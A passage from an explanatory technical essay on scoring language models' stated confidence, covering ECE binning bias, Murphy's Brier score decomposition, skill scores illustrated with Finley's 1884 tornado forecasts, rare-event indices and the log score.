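All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, and some later results are similar. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on standard and hard tasks, though several of them, such as Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, also predate 2026. Every model was more overconfident on the hard tasks, by between 12 and 40 points. The GPT model's overconfidence grew from 11 points to 37. Only the Claude model was underconfident on standard tasks, by 2.5 points, and it was overconfident by 19.6 points on hard ones. Its errors would therefore cancel on a test where about one task in nine was hard. The other eleven models in the paper were overconfident on both kinds of task, so adding easier tasks would lower their average overconfidence but not eliminate it.

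*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, found that the models recognised the very hardest tasks as hard. Below that level, their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's poor forecasts for open conjectures show that overconfidence on very hard problems persists. That test had no easy problems, so it can't show whether the model would be underconfident on them.

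### What bins hide and what they add

ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so underconfidence on easy questions cancels overconfidence on hard ones only when both fall in the same bin. They often do, because models' confidence figures cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. With ten equal-width bins, every figure above 90% lands in the last one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) notes that this clustering gives the last few bins all the weight in ECE.

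Suppose a model states 96% confidence on easy questions and gets 99% right, and states 91% on hard ones and gets 82% right. If a quarter of the questions are hard, its average confidence and accuracy are both 94.75%. ECE is 0 with ten equal bins, because both groups fall in the top bin, but 0.045 with twenty, because the groups fall in separate bins. Narrower bins can't separate questions with the same stated confidence, though, and models often state round numbers. On LifeEval, multiples of five made up 91% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models'.

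Narrower bins also introduce their own errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence close to 90%, the share it gets right will usually be slightly above or below 90% by chance. With all the answers in one bin, the average ECE over many such tests is about 0.024. With ten bins of ten answers, the average rises to about 0.07, because chance has more effect in small bins and ECE counts every deviation as an error.

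Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating models with known true calibration error, based on the outputs of ten image classifiers. ECE could come out too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the number of answers. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Confidence scores were most concentrated in the top bin on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers were most accurate, so the problem is likely to be greatest on easy tests.

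Bins holding equal numbers of answers consistently gave less biased results than bins of equal width, because they divide the crowded top of the confidence scale. Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method that uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Even this method needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2 points, and with fewer than 500, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. These thresholds come from simulations with evenly spread confidence, so they are only a rough guide for language models. Still, they are a reason for caution about Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.01 on the law school puzzles, which is based on 86 answers. Llama-3.1-70B's ECE of 0.52 on the same puzzles is far too large to be explained by the choice of bins.

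## Separating calibration from discrimination with the Murphy decomposition

When 3 in 13 questions are hard, the model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.090. A model with quite different faults could also score 0.090. Allan Murphy found a way to tell such models apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by splitting the score into three terms:

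$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, resolution is the separation of right answers from wrong ones, and uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. For the model that always states 90%, reliability and resolution are both 0, so uncertainty makes up its entire Brier score of 0.090.

### From bins to three terms

Suppose that all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Bin $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the accuracy over the whole test is $\bar a=\sum_k w_k a_k$. Each right answer in the bin adds $(1-p_k)^2$ to the squared error and each wrong one adds $p_k^2$, so the bin's Brier score is

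$$a_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-a_k)p_k^2=p_k^2-2a_kp_k+a_k=(p_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k)$$

The last step adds and subtracts $a_k^2$. The same identity showed earlier that the Brier score is proper, with a true probability where the bin's accuracy now stands. Averaging over the bins gives

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2+\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

Sanders published this two-part version in 1963, according to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a review of such decompositions for psychologists. The second sum is the "refinement" term that *Safetywashing* used to explain why the Brier score follows accuracy so closely.

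Murphy's version splits the second sum again. An outcome that is 1 with frequency $a$ and 0 otherwise has variance $a(1-a)$, so the sum is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins. The total variance over the test, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, equals this average plus the variance of the bins' accuracies around $\bar a$. Therefore

$$\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)=\bar a(1-\bar a)-\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

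and substituting this into the two-part version gives

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

We can check the decomposition on the five answers scored at the start. Three had confidence 0.9 and accuracy 2/3, two had confidence 0.6 and accuracy 1/2, and overall accuracy was 0.6. Reliability is 0.037, resolution is 0.007 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.037 − 0.007 + 0.24 = 0.27, the same as before.

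Despite its name, a high reliability term is bad, because it is the square of the RMS calibration error.

Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between bins, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that it equals the variance the confidence figures would have after perfect recalibration. The figures themselves matter only for sorting answers into bins. Yates imagines a stock analyst who forecasts 0%, 20%, 40% and so on before every rise in the Dow Jones average, and 10%, 30%, 50% and so on before every fall. Those forecasts have perfect resolution, though a client would need to know which figures signal a rise. Resolution also ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, a classifier that is always wrong with full confidence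 has the highest possible resolution, along with a reliability term of 1. The same classifier would have an AUROC of 0, because AUROC does depend on whether confidence is higher for correct answers.

The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right and falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, and the two are equal only when no bin mixes right and wrong answers. On a very easy test, resolution is therefore small even when discrimination is excellent.

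### The two-group example

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows that the three terms are differences between ordinary Brier scores. When one tenth of the questions are hard, the two-group model's own confidences, 0.99 and 0.90, give a Brier score of 0.0419. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, 0.99 and 0.60, gives 0.0329. Replacing both with the overall accuracy of 0.951 gives 0.0466.

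Reliability is what the model loses by being miscalibrated, 0.0419 − 0.0329 = 0.0090. Resolution is what the recalibrated figures gain over the single overall figure, 0.0466 − 0.0329 = 0.0137. Uncertainty is the score of the single figure, 0.0466. The model's Brier score is therefore

$$0.0090-0.0137+0.0466=0.0419$$

The same calculation for other mixtures shows how easy questions affect each term.

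| Share of hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.3300 |
| Half | 0.0450 | 0.0380 | 0.1630 | 0.1700 |
| One tenth | 0.0090 | 0.0137 | 0.0466 | 0.0419 |
| One hundredth | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.0137 | 0.0131 |

Reliability shrinks in proportion to the share of hard questions, as ECE does. Resolution rises at first and then falls. It comes entirely from pooling the two groups, because confidence doesn't vary within either.

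The Brier score falls by 0.128 between the half-hard test and the one-tenth-hard test, mostly because uncertainty falls by 0.116. Reliability falls by 0.036, but the loss of 0.024 in resolution offsets most of that. On the easier test, reliability and resolution nearly cancel, so the Brier score is close to the uncertainty term, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Completely correcting the model's overconfidence on that test would lower the score only from 0.0419 to 0.0329.

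Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means it scores better than always forecasting the base rate. Dividing that improvement by the uncertainty term gives a skill score. The two-group model would meet this criterion on any test with fewer than about 41% hard questions, so it passes on the test with 10% hard questions and fails on the one with 50%.

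### Always stating the base rate

A forecaster who gives every answer the same confidence $c$ has only one bin, so resolution is 0 and the Brier score is $\bar a(1-\bar a)+(c-\bar a)^2$. Yates uses this formula to show that a constant forecaster scores best by stating the base rate, $\bar a$. Reliability is then also 0, so calibration is perfect and the Brier score equals the uncertainty term, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$.

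ECE can't detect the missing resolution because it compares each bin's accuracy only with that bin's confidence, not with the accuracy of other bins. A model that sorts its answers into two groups with 99% and 60% accuracy, and reports those figures as its confidence, gets an ECE of 0, but so does a model that reports its overall accuracy of 95.1% as its confidence in every answer.

Meteorologists call such constant forecasts "no skill", though Yates adds that choosing the right constant takes some knowledge. A banker, for example, could guess the average default rate on personal loans much better than a layperson. For a language model, a developer can find the constant by grading a sample of its answers, much as Chidambaram and Ge did with their image classifier.

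Confidence that merely stays near the base rate gets some of the same benefit. In *Beyond Confidence*, twelve models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each task, along with other qualities such as the task's effort and pleasantness. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities of success. On hard tasks, pleasantness had a lower reliability term than confidence in ten of the twelve models. The researchers attribute the low calibration error of pleasantness to ratings that stay near the average whether the answer is right or wrong.

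Two of the commercial models in that study show why it helps to also report resolution. On standard tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash's confidence had a reliability term of 0.010, slightly better than GPT-5.2 mini's 0.013. But Gemini's resolution was 0.000 to three decimals, while GPT's was 0.018. The ceiling on resolution doesn't fully explain Gemini's result, because its effort ratings on the same tasks had a resolution of 0.010, which means they separated right from wrong answers better than its confidence ratings did.

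### When confidence varies inside a bin

The derivation assumed one confidence figure per bin. In practice, a bin usually covers a range, and researchers use its average confidence as $p_k$. The three terms then add up to the Brier score of those averages, which can differ from the model's actual score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out the difference:

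$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}+\sum_k w_k\mathrm{Var}_k(p)-2\sum_k w_k\mathrm{Cov}_k(p,y)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_k(p)$ is the variance of confidence within bin $k$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_k(p,y)$ is the covariance between confidence and outcome within that bin. The covariance is positive if the more confident answers in the bin are right more often.

The two-group model shows the effect when its two confidence levels, 0.90 and 0.99, fall in one bin. If one tenth of the questions are hard, that bin has an average confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.951. Resolution drops to 0 and reliability to 0.0009, so the three terms give 0.0475 instead of the actual Brier score of 0.0419. Adding the within-bin variance of confidence, 0.0007, and subtracting the covariance term, 0.0063, corrects the total. ECE is 0.03 whether the groups share a bin or have separate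 ones, but reliability is ten times smaller in the shared bin, because the hard questions' 30-point gap is averaged down to 3 points before it is squared.

Statisticians disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, arguing that a one-to-one recalibration of the probabilities can't easily remove them. Siegert's method of subtracting Brier scores leaves them in reliability. In the shared bin, that method gives a reliability of −0.0047. The negative value means replacing the model's confidence with the bin's accuracy made the forecasts worse, so the differences in confidence within the bin must have been useful.

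With enough bins, the discrepancy is usually small. Siegert's 2013 paper used ten bins for ten years of daily temperature forecasts in Dresden, and the three terms summed to 0.0875 against an actual Brier score of 0.0868. Stephenson and colleagues found that with very few bins, the sum was up to 25% too high for forecasts of sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific.

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, and chance then inflates both reliability and resolution, as it does ECE. In simulations with 250 forecasts and six probability levels, the 2013 paper found that both terms averaged about 0.003 above their true values of 0.034 and 0.029.

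### Three confidence signals on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues used the decomposition to compare three confidence signals in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions at each of six levels: well-known facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult facts, grade-school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. The researchers kept 100 questions from each level for testing.

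The first signal was stated confidence, which the models gave by choosing one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The second was sampling agreement, or how closely ten sampled answers to a question matched in meaning. The third came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations before the model starts answering. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the ten samples would disagree. They recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and level.

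Their preregistered prediction was that sampling agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst, but it failed. ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement, and these differences could be due to chance. But each signal covered a different set of questions. All three were available for 842 questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations of model and level. The one base model contributed none, because it used essentially only two of the five labels. The models answered 28% of the 842 correctly.

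| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first of the three methods on ECE and sampling agreement ranks last, but the Brier score reverses this order. The uncertainty term is 0.202 for all three, so it doesn't explain the reversal. Compared with stated confidence, sampling agreement has worse calibration, which adds 0.006 to its Brier score, and better resolution, which subtracts 0.032. It also takes about ten times as much computing, since the model has to answer every question ten times.

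Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations, it never exceeded 50% after recalibration. Ghosh and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. On these questions, always predicting 28% would have given a better ECE (0) than all three signals but a worse Brier score (0.202).

The models got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong on this hard test. ECE therefore gives too good a score to confidence that clusters near the base rate, whether the test is hard (around 28% here) or easy (around 95%). An overconfident model is more likely to benefit on the easy test, because it already tends to state confidence near 95%. The Qwen models' numeric ratings were mostly 90 or higher and came down to 28% only after recalibration, so the low ECE doesn't show that the models state well-calibrated confidence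 unaided.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) warns that noise inflates reliability estimates near zero, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. With 842 answers in five to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated signal would have a reliability of roughly 0.001 to 0.002 by chance. Stated confidence and the probe are both at about that level, and only sampling agreement is clearly miscalibrated.

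The differences in resolution are much larger, although some of each signal's resolution probably comes from pooling levels that differ in difficulty. The study also covers only one family of small models, and the matched questions come from only a third of its combinations. It gives good evidence that ECE can rank confidence signals in the wrong order, and weaker evidence that sampling agreement would rank first in other models.

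### Why uncertainty doesn't compare across tests

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three terms for two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set ten times. The researchers compared each model's stated confidence with a probe they had trained on other TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer was right. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

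| Question set (accuracy) | Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
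| SimpleQA (7%) | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The probe is better calibrated than stated confidence on every set and also has higher resolution, so the two measures agree here, unlike in the Qwen2.5 study. The three terms don't add up exactly for stated confidence because it varies within bins. Xi and colleagues report this discrepancy as 0.003 to 0.006, but their figures for Qwen3-14B give gaps of up to 0.017.

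They warn that the uncertainty term is comparable only within one model and one dataset. On TriviaQA, the probe's Brier score was 0.081, far better than the score of about 0.20 from always stating the base rate. On SimpleQA, the probe scored 0.076, worse than the base rate's score of about 0.06, and had almost no resolution. Comparing only the probe's two scores would wrongly suggest that it did slightly better on SimpleQA.

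Yates had described the same problem with two imaginary doctors. One has a Brier score of 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and the other has a score of 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Uncertainty, the score someone would get by always stating the base rate, is 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first doctor therefore did worse than someone who always stated the base rate, while the second did better, even though the first doctor's score is lower and lower scores are better.

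SimpleQA also shows that a low uncertainty term doesn't guarantee a low Brier score. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.532 there, nearly all of it from the reliability term. The uncertainty term is the same at 5% accuracy as at 95%, but overconfidence can raise the score far more when most answers are wrong. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would score 0.95 at 5% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%.

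Missing confidence values can change the uncertainty term even within one model and dataset. On EntityQuestions, the term was 0.207 for stated confidence and 0.196 for the probe. About 10% of the responses had no usable stated confidence, so the first figure excludes them. It implies an accuracy of about 29% on the remaining responses, compared with 27% overall, so the excluded responses were wrong more often than average.

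The restriction to one model is needed because each model produces its own set of right and wrong answers to factual questions, so two models' uncertainty terms can differ even on identical questions. Two weather forecasters who predict rain for the same days face the same outcomes, and therefore the same uncertainty. The same is true of the models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which forecast events in prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The paper compares two models only on markets that both forecast, so that neither benefits from easier questions.

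## Skill scores, base rates and rare errors

A forecaster who always states the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 on a test where half the answers are right, and 0.02 on one where 98% are right. Skill scores allow for this by measuring how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate. Scholars from several fields began devising them in 1884, after a series of tornado forecasts with more than 95% accuracy proved less accurate than never forecasting a tornado.

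### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results in one table.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
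| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert argued that Finley had mistakenly treated forecasts of a rare event and of its absence as equally difficult.

Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Three scores from the debate, all still in use, reward this difference.

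| Score | Calculation | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) | 0.22 |
| Peirce | 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.52 |
| Heidke | (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) | 0.36 |

Gilbert's score leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. It is the share of hits among the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both, corrected for luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits, so Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both the number of hits and the 123.

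The logician C. S. Peirce corrected for the rarity of tornadoes by treating occasions with and without one separately. Finley forecast a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one occurred and on 2.6% of the occasions when none did. Peirce's score is the first percentage minus the second. He interpreted it as the share of forecasts made by an infallible forecaster if a random forecaster had made the rest.

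The Heidke score corrects accuracy for luck. Random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would be right 94.7% of the time. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, which is 36% of the way from 94.7% to 100%, so his Heidke score is 36%. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published this formula in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke.

A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0 on all three scores. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, shows another advantage of the corrections. If Finley had withdrawn about half of his tornado forecasts at random, his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but his Peirce score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.26.

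According to Murphy, Doolittle thought it was a fallacy to average success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions", and said that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Doolittle claimed no scientific value for the formula now named after Heidke. This objection to averaging applies equally to a language model's scores on easy and hard questions.

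### Equitable scores and proper scores

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy formalized the demand for a fair zero point as a property called equitability. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) divides the definition into two requirements. All random forecasters, including those who always give the same forecast, must get the same expected score. The score must also be a weighted sum of the four counts in the table, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only the Peirce score and linear functions of it meet both requirements.

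Accuracy fails the first requirement badly, since always forecasting a tornado would have scored 1.8% and never forecasting one 98.2%. Hogan and colleagues would drop the second requirement but consider the first essential, because without it a forecaster with some skill can rank below one who guesses. Gilbert's score, which meteorologists often call the "equitable threat score", fails both. It fails the first only slightly, because the expected score for random forecasts is positive but drops below 0.01 with more than about 30 cases.

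Scores for probabilities can't be equitable in this sense if they are also proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove this for every score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast. Let $S_1(p)$ be the penalty for stating $p$ when the answer is right and $S_0(p)$ the penalty when it is wrong. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, always stating $p$ has an expected penalty of

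$$a\,S_1(p)+(1-a)\,S_0(p)$$

For a score to be equitable, this must be the same for every $p$. For a score to be strictly proper, this must be lower at $p=a$ than anywhere else, since otherwise a forecaster who believed $a$ could do as well by stating a different value. No score can therefore be both equitable and strictly proper.

Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than giving all unskilled forecasts the same score. Under a proper score, different unskilled forecasts get different scores, so there is no unique zero point for skill. A forecaster can do worse than the base rate and still do better than random probabilities. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best score that any unskilled forecast could achieve, which for the Brier score means beating the base rate.

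### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score makes that comparison:

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{\mathrm{Brier}_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the reference forecast scores 0. If the reference is the base rate, $\mathrm{Brier}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the uncertainty term $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ from Murphy's decomposition. The results for the two-group example follow.

| Share of hard questions | Model's Brier score | Reference's Brier score | Brier skill score |
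|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3300 | 0.2400 | −0.38 |
| Half | 0.1700 | 0.1630 | −0.04 |
| One tenth | 0.0419 | 0.0466 | +0.10 |
| One hundredth | 0.0131 | 0.0137 | +0.04 |
| None | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |

The same model appears to have negative skill when half the questions are hard and positive skill when a tenth are. But it never beats the reference within either group, matching it on easy questions and doing worse on hard ones. The positive scores come from mixing the groups, because a single base rate takes no account of which questions are easy.

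The top of the scale is also hard to interpret. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) objects that a score of 1 requires knowing every outcome in advance, which is usually impossible. Even if the two-group model corrected its overconfidence completely by stating 60% on hard questions, it would score only 0.29 on the test where one tenth of the questions are hard. To score higher, it would have to distinguish its wrong answers on hard questions from its right ones.

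### Which base rate?

The usual reference is the share of right answers in the test itself, which nobody knows until the test is over. Meteorologists have long argued about whether to use this kind of reference. According to Murphy, Clayton complained in 1889 that Gilbert's score used the frequency of events during the forecast period instead of an earlier one. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, made a similar objection to a textbook chapter by Bob Livezey, who recommended the test frequencies except where historical ones are stable and very well known. Glahn argued that the historical record is the fair reference because it is all a forecaster has when making a forecast.

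Taking the base rate from the test also makes the skill score improper. The Brier score is proper and would stay proper if divided by a constant, but this denominator depends on the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score is then proper only in the limit of a large sample. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it happens to make few errors, the denominator is small, so any gap between its confidence and its accuracy lowers the score more. The model therefore gets its best expected skill score by stating about 91%, which is closer to its accuracy on tests where it makes few errors. With thousands of questions, the distortion almost disappears.

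A developer can remove it entirely by estimating the model's accuracy on separate questions and fixing the reference before the test. Comparing models would still be a problem, because each model's reference depends on its own accuracy. Suppose one model gets 95% of a test right with a Brier score of 0.045, and another gets 80% right with a Brier score of 0.120. Their references score 0.0475 and 0.16, so their skill scores are 0.05 and 0.25. The second model has the higher skill score despite its lower accuracy and much worse Brier score. Its stated confidence is a bigger improvement over always stating its average accuracy, which is useful to know but doesn't make it the better choice.

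Wheatcroft would report the difference between two scores instead of a ratio, because the ratio is biased on a finite sample, while the difference is right on average. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two forecasters of a quantity such as temperature have equally large random errors, so neither has any skill relative to the other. Their expected skill score over $N$ forecasts is nevertheless $-2/(N-2)$, or −0.11 with 20 forecasts. Using differences would also make the sign change in the two-group example look smaller. The model's Brier score is 0.007 worse than the reference's when half the questions are hard and 0.005 better when a tenth are.

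### Twenty errors in a thousand

If a model gets 98% of 1,000 questions right, its 20 errors are about as rare as the tornadoes Finley tried to forecast, which occurred on 1.8% of occasions. A model that never doubted its answers would be right 98% of the time, as would a forecaster who never predicted a tornado. The skill score is unstable because it divides by the uncertainty term, which is only 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

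If the model states 99% confidence for all 1,000 answers, its skill score is −0.005. If it instead states 50% for five of the 20 wrong answers, which are half a percent of the test, the score is 0.18. Luck can have an even larger effect. If the model has a one-in-four chance of stating 50% for each wrong answer, it will usually do so for two to nine of the 20, giving a skill score between 0.07 and 0.33.

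Finley's sample had 2,803 tornado forecasts but only 51 tornadoes, so his skill score was still uncertain. Stephenson puts the standard error of the Peirce score of 0.52 at 0.069, nearly all of it due to the small number of tornadoes. With 20 tornadoes, the standard error would have been about 0.11. Similarly, adding easy questions to a language model's test does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they add very few errors.

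The small denominator also makes the skill score treat underconfidence and overconfidence very differently. For a model that states the same confidence $c$ for every answer,

$$\mathrm{BSS}=-\frac{(c-\bar a)^2}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}$$

On an easy test, an underconfident model can get a very low skill score while a model that always states 100% confidence gets one close to 0. On the SAT reading questions, o3 averaged 98% accuracy and 76% confidence. Its confidence varied from answer to answer, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated 76% would score −2.5. At 60% accuracy, the same 22-point gap would give a score of only −0.20. Always stating 100% would score −0.02 at 98% accuracy and −0.67 at 60%.

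### Measures made for rare events

Scores for yes-or-no forecasts have a related problem. A model's confidence can be turned into such forecasts by flagging every answer below a chosen confidence level as probably wrong. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of right answers that are flagged.

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, showed how common scores behave as an event becomes rarer. Correct forecasts of "no event" far outnumber hits, misses and false alarms, so accuracy approaches 100% even for random guesses. In practice, the hit rate for weather events also falls toward 0 as they become rarer, which pulls the Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores toward 0 too. Good and bad forecasters' scores approach 0 at different rates, but because they all end up near 0, rare events can seem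 impossible to forecast.

Their extreme dependency score measures that speed. With $p$ as the base rate of the event,

$$\mathrm{EDS}=\frac{\log p-\log H}{\log p+\log H}$$

A perfect forecaster has $H=1$ and scores 1. A forecaster who predicts the event at random, as often as it happens, has $H=p$ and scores 0. The researchers tested the new score on 6,266 rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, raising the amount of rain that counted as an event. The Peirce and Gilbert scores fell toward 0 for heavy rain. The new score settled near 0.65 for the British weather service's forecasts and near 0.35 for forecasts that repeated the last six hours' rainfall.

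The score has a serious loophole, because it ignores false alarms. Someone who always forecasts the event has a hit rate of 1 and a perfect score. It also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an example in which the hit rate is 0.55 and the false-alarm rate 0.05 throughout, but the score falls from 0.59 to 0.34 as the event's frequency rises from 10% to 30%. Replacing $p$ with $F$ solves both problems:

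$$\mathrm{EDI}=\frac{\log F-\log H}{\log F+\log H}$$

This extremal dependence index is 0.67 at both frequencies. A symmetric version, SEDI, gives the same result whether the event is an error or a correct answer. Ferro and Stephenson advise using either index only after adjusting the threshold so that forecasts of the event are as common as the event.

Such an index would let us compare how well strong language models recognise their few mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the effect of easy questions. Ferro and Stephenson call a measure independent of the base rate if it depends only on $H$ and $F$, but these rates stay the same only when the added cases resemble the old ones. Easy questions differ from the old ones because they add right answers that the model rarely flags. The Peirce score meets their definition too, yet it changes in the two-group example. If we flag every answer given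 with 90% confidence, the score is 0.60 when half the questions are hard, 0.75 when a tenth are and 0.28 when a hundredth are.

Rare-event measures also need large samples. Hogan and colleagues tested two, the odds ratio skill score and an earlier symmetric version of the extreme dependency score, on an event with a 2% base rate and 1,000 cases. This is equivalent to a model making 20 errors on a 1,000-question test. Random forecasts should score 0, but they averaged about −0.5, and the bias shrank to 0.01 only beyond 25,000 cases. The bias arises because 20 flags placed at random among the 1,000 answers miss every error about two times in three, which gives the lowest possible score of −1.

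### The log score near certainty

Flags discard the difference between 99% and 99.99% confidence, and the Brier score barely changes with it. Stephenson and colleagues note that a well-calibrated forecaster's Brier score approaches 0 as events get rarer, which makes it uninformative. The logarithmic (log) score is also proper but is much more sensitive near certainty. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Wheatcroft uses base-2 logarithms, which give a score in bits.

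A wrong answer with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.980 on the Brier score and 6.6 bits on the log score. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier penalty is barely higher, at 0.9998, because it can never exceed 1. The log penalty doubles to 13.3 bits and becomes infinite at 100% confidence.

The table applies this to a model that gets 980 of 1,000 answers right and states the same confidence for all of them.

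| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0196 | 0.141 |
| 99% | 0.0197 | 0.147 |
| 99.9% | 0.0200 | 0.201 |
| 99.99% | 0.0200 | 0.266 |
| 100% | 0.0200 | infinite |

A model that states 99.9% confidence in every answer but is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors per thousand answers, where its stated confidence implies one. Its Brier score is only 2% worse than if it had stated 98%, but its log score is 42% worse. The log score is more informative if people will rely on the model without checking because it states near certainty.

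The drawback of the log score is that a few answers can dominate the result. One wrong answer with 100% confidence makes the average infinite, whatever the model did on the other 999. Researchers can avoid this by capping confidence, but the cap then sets the maximum penalty, which is 10 bits at 99.9% and 20 bits at 99.9999%. Grading mistakes also matter more. Wrongly rejecting one correct answer that had 99.99% confidence adds 13 bits, while the well-calibrated model in the table has a total penalty of only 141 bits for the whole test. Because an easy test has few real errors, a handful of grading mistakes could make up a large part of either score, and the log score magnifies them most when the model was rightly confident.

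### Skill scores for code and prediction markets

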